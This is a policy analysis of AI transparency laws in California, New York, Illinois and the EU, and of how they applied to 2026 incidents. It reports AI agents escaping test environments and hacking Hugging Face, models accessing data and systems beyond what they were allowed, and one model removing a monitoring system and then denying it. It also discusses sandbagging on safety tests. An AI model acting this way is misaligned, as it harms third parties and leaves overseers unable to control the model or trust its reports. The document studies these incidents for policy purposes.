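In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that admissions had fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The critics responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the reply's data still started in 1995 and so missed the outbreak's peak in 1994. When they added two earlier years, the evidence of an effect disappeared. The critics' argument is stronger. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the hospital result it is harder to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens.

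Evidence from other fields is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, though the effect was "minimal". In another study they cite, school grades affected local house prices in the short term, but the effect faded because the grades fluctuated so much from year to year. Earlier work by Ho found that New York's restaurant inspectors differed too much from one another for their grades to be reliable, and that grading distorted how the city used its enforcement staff.

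Companies can also improve a published score without improving what it is supposed to measure. A 2003 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that report cards on heart surgery reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital that avoids the sickest patients will have fewer deaths without its surgeons getting any better. Leslie similarly warned in an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal.

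An AI developer required to publish a biology score could game it in much the same way, by choosing an easy answer format or doing less to bring out the model's full ability. A low score would look reassuring, so the developer would have a reason to test badly. A law can reduce this problem by specifying the tests, but developers may then prepare their models specifically for those tests.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

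The conditions hold much better for some kinds of safety information than for others. The table gives a rough judgement of each kind, based on how developers have tested and disclosed so far.

| Information | Do customers bear the harm? | Can outsiders check it? | Would outsiders notice if it were missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a model resists malicious instructions hidden in what it reads | Mostly | Yes, by testing the released model | Usually |
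| Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Very little | Partly, with the developer's help | Often |
| How well the company controls models it uses internally | Very little | Only from inside the company | Seldom |
| Incidents confined to the company's own computers | Very little | Only from inside the company | Almost never |

Unravelling should work fairly well in the first row. A business that lets an AI agent read its email will lose money if a hidden instruction makes the agent leak data, so it has reason to choose a model that resists such instructions and to ask developers for evidence. In the last two rows, customers apply little pressure, and readers don't know what information is missing.

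Business customers may be the strongest commercial reason for openness. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than those selling to consumers or to both, and the three highest scorers all sold mainly to businesses. Only four companies were in that group, so this could be a coincidence, but it is the pattern one would expect if business customers encourage disclosure. A large business can employ experts to read the documents and can refuse to sign a contract without them. But its interests are narrow. It will care about the source of the training data if it could be sued over that data, but it has much less reason to ask about novel pathogens. Some customers, such as biologists whose legitimate questions a model refuses to answer, may even prefer weaker safeguards.

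A reputation for safety is valuable to developers, but they may not need to disclose much to get one. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Customers may also trust the best-known developers without seeing the evidence, as they do Maricopa's best restaurants.

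Reputation also works best when customers can eventually judge quality for themselves. Jin and Leslie (2009) found in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* that belonging to a chain or having many repeat customers gave restaurants a reason to keep clean. Franchised restaurants tended to rely on the chain's good name while doing less to protect it. Overall, reputation was not enough, since only 25% of Los Angeles restaurants had A-grade hygiene before the introduction of hygiene grade cards, according to the magazine *Choices*. Reputation is a much weaker check on catastrophic AI risk, because someone could use a model every day for years without learning whether it would help a terrorist. Careless developers can also benefit from the trust that careful ones have earned for the industry, much as franchised restaurants benefited from their chain's good name.

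Developers compete for researchers as well as customers. Some researchers worry about catastrophic risk, and a safety framework helps them compare employers before accepting a job. Once hired, they can see whether the company follows it, so they can detect a misleading disclosure much more easily than any customer can. They can complain or leave, and a company that depends on a small number of specialists should take that seriously. The strength of this motive depends on how many candidates would turn down better pay or the chance to work on a more advanced model for the sake of safety, and there is little public evidence on that. The need to attract and keep researchers also gives a company no reason to tell the public what its staff already know.

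Finally, developers may disclose to influence regulation. When a law copies existing practice, as SB 53 did with safety frameworks, a company that already follows that practice can comply cheaply, while its competitors have to catch up. Another company may publish the same documents to persuade legislators that no law is needed, and that motive will weaken once a law no longer seems likely.

Both possibilities make the record since 2023 hard to interpret. Like the Los Angeles restaurants that could choose whether to display their grades, developers disclosed voluntarily while they had reason to expect a compulsory rule, so what they disclosed is weak evidence of how much they would publish if they were confident that no such rule was coming.

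## What do transparency laws require that voluntary practice does not?

Developers had reason to expect compulsory rules, and such rules now apply in California and the European Union. New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. For a company that already publishes a safety framework and a detailed system card, these laws add little that the public will see. They mostly add deadlines, fines for false statements and broken promises, protection for some employees who report dangers, and confidential reports to governments.

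### What California counts as a catastrophe

SB 53's main duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a precise meaning in the statute. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices doesn't count. The model must also have done one of three things:

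- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition covers much smaller disasters than OpenAI's voluntary framework does. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused $5 billion of damage, that would count as a catastrophe under California's law, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The law therefore requires OpenAI to explain how it handles dangers that its own policy could leave out.

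In another respect, the law is narrower than OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, which cover attacks directed by a person as well as attacks by a model acting alone. A criminal who closely directs a model through a cyberattack is supervising it, so the attack probably falls outside the law's definition, however much damage it does.

Only the developer has the figures to show whether a model has passed 10^26 operations, but this matters less under California's law because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much computing power. New York uses the same threshold and expects both OpenAI and Anthropic to register as large frontier developers, according to The Paypers (2026). This is further evidence that California's law covers more than the two companies CSIS named.

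### What readers get from SB 53

SB 53's most useful requirement for readers is that a developer must publish its report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Several of the late system cards from 2025 would now be hard to defend. xAI's delay with Grok 4 would be a clear violation if Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train the model is right. Google couldn't excuse a late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, because the statute has no such exception. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model would now depend on how much computing went into training it, not on OpenAI's view of its abilities.

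Developers still have some control over when they must report. The reporting duty also applies to "substantially modified" versions of existing models, but each developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company that updates its models every few weeks could set a high threshold and publish few reports.

The law is much less demanding about what a report contains. A large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It doesn't have to give a sample question, explain how it elicited the model's capabilities, or state a margin of error. A few paragraphs might be enough to comply, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains far more than that. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice,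 but a company that cut its system cards to the legal minimum would face no penalty.

### What only the state sees

Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are the main legal source of information about models that the public can't use, but the statute doesn't specify what they must cover. A company could comply without saying how much of the training process a human expert reviews, which is the first thing Charnock and colleagues ask about usage. The Office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, so researchers won't be able to point out what is missing.

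Critical safety incidents are the other confidential category. An event counts if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

| Type of incident | What must be true before the developer has to report it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Somebody dies or suffers bodily injury |
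| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | This shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour |

Under these conditions, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to file an incident report unless someone was hurt. A report filed after a stolen model has injured someone is much less useful as a warning.

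OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it could qualify only as deception. The agents were taking part in a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking, not whether they would deceive their developer. Lawyers could also dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all, and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the definition doesn't clearly include the best-known incident of 2026, it probably excludes many smaller ones.

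If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours rather than the usual 15 days. The state can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security.

### Employees, false statements and fines

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, and may not make them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and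 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only a small group of employees. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and SB 53 doesn't protect either group for talking to a journalist. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter. No voluntary framework binds a company this way, and employees know about many things that outsiders can't check. But the law mainly helps when employees understand a danger and are afraid to report it. At OpenAI, staff raised some of the early warnings about the agents, but leaders didn't grasp how significant the warnings were.

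The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This helps with the selective reporting that Milgrom described, since a developer that presented its best few results as the whole set might well be making a misleading statement. A developer that didn't mention the other tests would be harder to catch.

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers and may not exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it, so a fine will deter a rich company mainly through the lawsuit and bad publicity that come with it. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that ignored its framework for a year might have committed one or several hundred.

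### New York gives the state more control

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act much closer to California's SB 53, which may make compliance easier for companies that work in several states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the final text, published by the New York State Senate, the framework, the report on each model and the definition of a critical safety incident are almost the same as in SB 53. Most of the differences give New York officials more power over the information they receive.

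From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must be registered to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It must name its owners and contact people, renew the registration at least every two years, and pay its share of the cost of running the law. These details have little to do with safety, but the state must also publish a list of registered developers, which will give the public an official record of which companies accept that the law covers them. California keeps no such list. Failing to register can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for these companies.

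New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the attack on Hugging Face counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI could argue in California that its 15 days began only when it connected its own models with the attack. New York could argue that the 72 hours began with the earlier warnings, so a company would have less to gain there from failing to connect the warnings to an incident.

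New York's law differs in smaller ways too:

- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of its approach.
- A developer that wants to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.
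- The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation but $3 million for each later one.
- The act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and require companies to report or publish more, for example by filing their frameworks with the state or describing what happened after an incident. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review companies' frameworks. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

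### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires annual independent audits, an idea that New York dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies these audits as SB 315's significant step beyond the California and New York laws.

The duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin in two stages, which is why descriptions of the law give different starting dates. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when registration, incident reports, reports on new models and whistleblower protections begin. Large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028. In 2027, a large developer must therefore summarize the assessments it made under its framework even though Illinois doesn't yet require it to have one, but in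 practice California's law already requires one.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements, including whether it has followed its own framework, as that section requires. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and describes any material deviations. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

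The company chooses and pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, but it is less clear whether a joint business group, like the one Anthropic has with Accenture, would count. The law gives auditors more independence than most voluntary arrangements so far, but a company that dislikes its auditor can still hire a different one the following year.

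Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification. The required audit does verify whether a company followed its own framework, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. The audit also does not cover the section on incident reports, so an auditor might never check whether the company reported everything it should have.

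Two other provisions have attracted less attention. Summaries in model reports must be machine-readable, which should make it easier for researchers to collect results from different companies, though it won't make the tests comparable. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith, without limiting protection to safety staff or specifying who must receive the disclosure. This protection could be considerably stronger than California's, depending on how courts read it.

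### Europe sends more to the regulator

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so its duties cover more models. Most of the detail on these duties is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. A company that signs it gives the AI Office its safety framework, and a report on each model, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, which is much closer to a full argument than the summaries American states require.

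The European code entitles the public to less information than officials receive. A signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore know more about a model than Californian officials do, even though a European reader who relies on the code alone could know less than a reader in California.

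The code's incident rules fill some of the gaps in SB 53. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the signatory can't find anyone qualified.

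Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. A company that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties, but it has to show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the act. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The American state laws give regulators no comparable powers over models.

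### Who sees what

In the table, "regulator" means that only a government body receives the information. The last column shows the EU's rules for companies that have signed the code.

| Information | Voluntary practice | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public at 12 companies by December 2025 | Public | Public | Public from 2028 | Regulator; public summary if necessary |
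| Risk assessment of a new model | Public, in varying detail | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Regulator; public summary if necessary |
| Risks from internal use | Seldom public | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, in part |
| Serious incidents | Public if the company chooses | Regulator; anonymized yearly report | Regulator; anonymized yearly report from 2028 | Regulator; anonymized yearly report from 2029 | Regulator |
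| Audit of compliance | Rare | Not required | Not required | Public from 2028, with redactions | Not required |
| Which developers or models the law covers | Does not apply | No list | Public list of developers | Public list of developers | Public list of models |

The laws mostly require companies to publish what the leading ones were already publishing, and keep confidential what those companies were reluctant to publish. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a model's escape could help an attacker. But Anthropic has published risk analyses of its internal models, and OpenAI has published incidents that happened on its own computers, without any obvious disaster. The laws could probably have required short public versions of both kinds of disclosure.

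The difference is larger for companies that published little before. A company that promised a framework at Seoul but never published one must now publish one if it passes the computing and revenue thresholds and does business in California.

### Is California's law too flexible?

One criticism of SB 53, based on its text, is that it lets developers choose their own thresholds. A framework must describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but no official has to approve them. Anthropic made the CB-2 threshold in its own policy harder to reach. A company that did the same in a framework covered by SB 53 would have to publish a justification, but no one would have to accept it.

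The second criticism, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that the act lacks routine checks. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but the act doesn't require any agency to read the frameworks or the reports on new models, or to compare either with what a company did.

A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill that relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. The main argument for this approach is that AI changes quickly. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom wrote that any effective framework must "keep pace with the technology itself", a passage quoted in another Assembly analysis.

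OpenAI has already had to retire tests on which its models reached or neared the top score. If legislators had written a passing score on an older test into SB 53 in 2025, the requirement might have been useless within a year. A bad threshold in a statute could be worse than none, because companies would have to spend time on it and could cite it as proof of safety.

Illinois will require auditors to compare a company's conduct with its framework, which they can do however often the framework changes, so the need for flexibility doesn't explain why nobody checks compliance. Regulators can also have some of the flexibility. New York lets an office add reporting requirements without a new statute, and the EU lets the AI Office judge a company's reasoning for each model. Both approaches need officials who understand the technology, and those officials could still ask for the wrong things. California's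 approach needs fewer experts in government, but that is an argument about cost and competence rather than the speed of technological change.

Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with outside review of AI. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have a defence if someone sued it over an injury or property damage. This would give companies a strong reason to seek outside review, but also a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed a state register of AI auditors, standards for their conduct, and a way for the public to report misconduct. The register wouldn't require a frontier developer to hire an auditor, but it would complement a law like Illinois's, which lets the company choose its auditor.

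## What has happened since disclosure became a legal duty?

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a separate framework to comply with it, and a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it. California had also sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, but the two laws cited on the front of the complaint are much older than SB 53. SB 53 probably did not require companies to report most of the year's publicly known incidents.

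### One framework for the law, another by choice

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, an article for people who build software on these models, Kira Nolan says OpenAI's document maps the company's existing practices to particular laws, mainly SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Google DeepMind had published no separate document by then.

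OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the four dangers that the EU code asks its signatories to examine, which are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for the last two. OpenAI dropped persuasion from that policy in 2025 but now covers manipulation, a closely related danger, in a document written for regulators. The Preparedness Framework does have thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is not one of the four, although OpenAI could treat it as part of loss of control. The newer Frontier Governance Framework also describes how OpenAI reports on models, responds to incidents, and consults outside experts. OpenAI says its voluntary policy still goes further than the law requires.

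Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its SB 53 framework also cover different things. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack by a model acting alone as a catastrophic risk, so a framework that complies with the law has to cover such attacks. The law also requires a framework to explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic makes promises that the law doesn't require, such as regular risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry, and a delay in a few competitive situations.

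Kira Nolan writes that a company can revise its voluntary policy whenever it wants but can't edit its compliance framework without legal exposure. This overstates the difference, because SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its compliance framework too, if it publishes its reasons. In one respect Anthropic's voluntary policy is harder to change, because the company requires its board to approve every revision.

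If a company has only one document and relies on it to comply with SB 53, the law covers its ambitious promises along with its modest ones. Google DeepMind would be in this position if it relied on its Frontier Safety Framework. This is good for the public, but it also gives the company a reason to remove the ambitious promises or write a second document.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the dispute that followed was about the wording of the older policy.

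OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model has High cybersecurity risk, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. If the claim is right, OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework.

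OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card released with the model. According to the card, the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had looked for this ability using substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have it. It also admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

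The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't prove that the new one fell short. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

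OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a misaligned model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to do damage. But a company would normally put such an important condition in the rule itself, and OpenAI explained it only in the document that accompanied the release. The Midas Project seems to have the better argument about what the text means. Its argument about the model is weaker, because a high score on an autonomy benchmark doesn't show that a model is autonomous enough to be dangerous.

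The California attorney general's office told Beatrice Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine, ruling or settlement appears to have followed.

To prove a violation, the state would have to establish what the sentence in the framework meant, whether the model met the condition, and which safeguards were missing. OpenAI wrote the sentence, tested the model and has the safeguard records. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, so that drafters don't benefit from being unclear. SB 53 doesn't include such a rule for safety frameworks, and a court might not apply one. If companies get the benefit of the doubt, developers will have a reason to write vaguely under SB 53, because it is much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise of a particular safeguard at a particular test score.

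Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks for so little.

Still, the published documents were useful because they let an outside group compare the framework with the system card and make a specific accusation within days. OpenAI then had to give reasons. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would also have to decide whether a company in this position had substantially complied, and the public would see at least a redacted version of the auditor's finding.

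### California's case against OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. He had already opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and was also monitoring whether AI companies complied with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

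The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its front page, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the same two grounds. SB 53 could still become relevant because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices, and the state can use a violation of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful.

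The first claim is largely about false assurances. California says OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. In its complaint, the state also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 forbids a company to break its own published framework, but an internal policy on test environments may not be part of that framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state avoids this difficulty and doesn't have to connect the company's conduct with a catastrophic risk.

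The nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's conduct more than its statements. California argues that unsafe testing's possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court agrees, developers in California will have something close to a duty to test their models safely, a duty the Legislature left out of SB 53.

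The state wants a court order making OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each by OpenAI's foundation and its company, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than half the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court could count violations very differently, for example by the number of customers misled. The order would probably matter more than the fines, and SB 53 provides only for fines.

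California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, even an attorney general with subpoena power has had trouble getting a complete list, so it isn't surprising that the public doesn't have one. His inquiry did produce the figure of 80, but International Business Times UK points out that this is the company's own count of loss-of-control incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks.

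OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He cited OpenAI's technical report, the independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its framework for reporting misalignment, and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He has a point about the rest of the industry, since METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to control models during tests (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). But that doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold records. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

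Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements about the dangers of their technology. It cites a document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, as required by securities law, which protects investors. In that document, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Unfortunately, the lawsuit may also lead companies' lawyers to advise them to publish fewer candid warnings where the law gives them a choice, since those warnings could be used as evidence against them.

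### Which incidents did SB 53 require companies to report?

Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if somebody is hurt. Deception by a model can be reportable without any injury, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The table applies these definitions to some of the year's incidents, assuming none injured anyone. The Australian, Philadelphia and Georgia cases come from the non-profits' complaint, which cites press reports. The month of the Australian case comes from International Business Times UK.

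| Incident | Closest category | Did SB 53 require a report? | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | Loss of control | No | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents access non-public Australian government data, June | Loss of control | No | By September 23 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Deception | Probably not | July 16, and July 21 for OpenAI's part |
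| An Anthropic model sends a false report to Philadelphia police | Loss of control | No | By October 12 |
| An Anthropic model gets past a paywall to Georgia's vote counts | Loss of control | No | By October 25 |
| An OpenAI model blocks security alerts, October 3 | Deception | Probably not | October 20 |
| An OpenAI model removes a monitoring system and denies it, October 6 | Deception | Possibly | October 20 |

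The last case fits the definition best because it happened during ordinary work rather than in a test of deception. OpenAI could reply that one false statement about one piece of software doesn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and it did not put the case in its own most serious category. If the law required a report, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to file it, which put the deadline at October 21 at the earliest. OpenAI published the case on October 20, but nothing suggests that it did so because of the statute.

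The October 3 case is weaker because the model seems to have followed an instruction too literally, without deceiving anyone. The attack on Hugging Face had much worse consequences than either case, but it isn't clear that the agents deceived OpenAI.

Pho also concludes that SB 53 didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, called that a mistake. By August 24, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

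The 80 cases of lost control show how much the injury condition leaves out. A company could lose control of its agents every week for a year and not have to file a report in this category if no one was injured. The condition spares the Office of Emergency Services many trivial reports, but it also excludes the early warnings that would be most useful before someone is hurt.

Even if SB 53 had covered every row in the table, the public would not have learned about any of them from its confidential reports. Everything in the last column became public through victims, officials, journalists or the companies themselves.

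### New York and the European Union

New York has opened the portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027. The Paypers reports that DIGIT, the office running the portal, may take enforcement action against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. New York's shorter deadline for incident reports won't help much at first, because its definition of an incident is almost the same as California's. If California's 15-day rule didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, New York's 72-hour rule probably wouldn't have either. DIGIT can write rules that require more, and the 2026 incidents are a good reason to do so.

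The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it has had little time to establish an enforcement record. The EU code fits the Hugging Face attack better than either American law because it can require a report on a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. But the company would send that report to the AI Office rather than to the public. Documents the Commission requests also go to the regulator, and the public may never learn what it asked for or received.

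### The Carnegie report on SB 53's first year

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Singer and their colleagues judge SB 53 by whether it produces evidence. They argue that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious danger if they act too late. SB 53 is meant to help by making companies disclose evidence about risks, which can inform later laws. Under this approach, which they call "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check what the companies say about those practices.

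So far, California has trusted AI developers much more than it has verified what they say. The Carnegie report says the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The year's events support both recommendations. No authority has publicly determined whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards, and the attorney general has had to use subpoenas and a lawsuit to find out about OpenAI's incidents. The report also recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

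California still has to make other choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The Carnegie report argues that early decisions will shape how the state manages risk for years. This is especially plausible for the level of detail, because if the state accepts vague frameworks in the first few years, companies will reasonably assume that vague frameworks comply.

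The state may struggle to find people for this work. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Regulators need experts who understand the companies, but so few people know the subject that these experts will often come from the companies or leave to join them.

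### How much of the change is due to the law?

SB 53 clearly led to Anthropic's compliance framework, and SB 53 and the EU code together led to OpenAI's. But Kira Nolan observes that OpenAI's document doesn't commit the company to anything it wasn't already claiming to do. The main gain is that the attorney general can now hold the company to some of those claims.

The law may also have led developers to publish system cards more promptly, since delays like those of Google and xAI in 2025 would now be risky. However, the best evidence of prompt publication in 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had other reasons to publish. On-time cards from xAI, which has a poorer record, would be stronger evidence of the law's effect.

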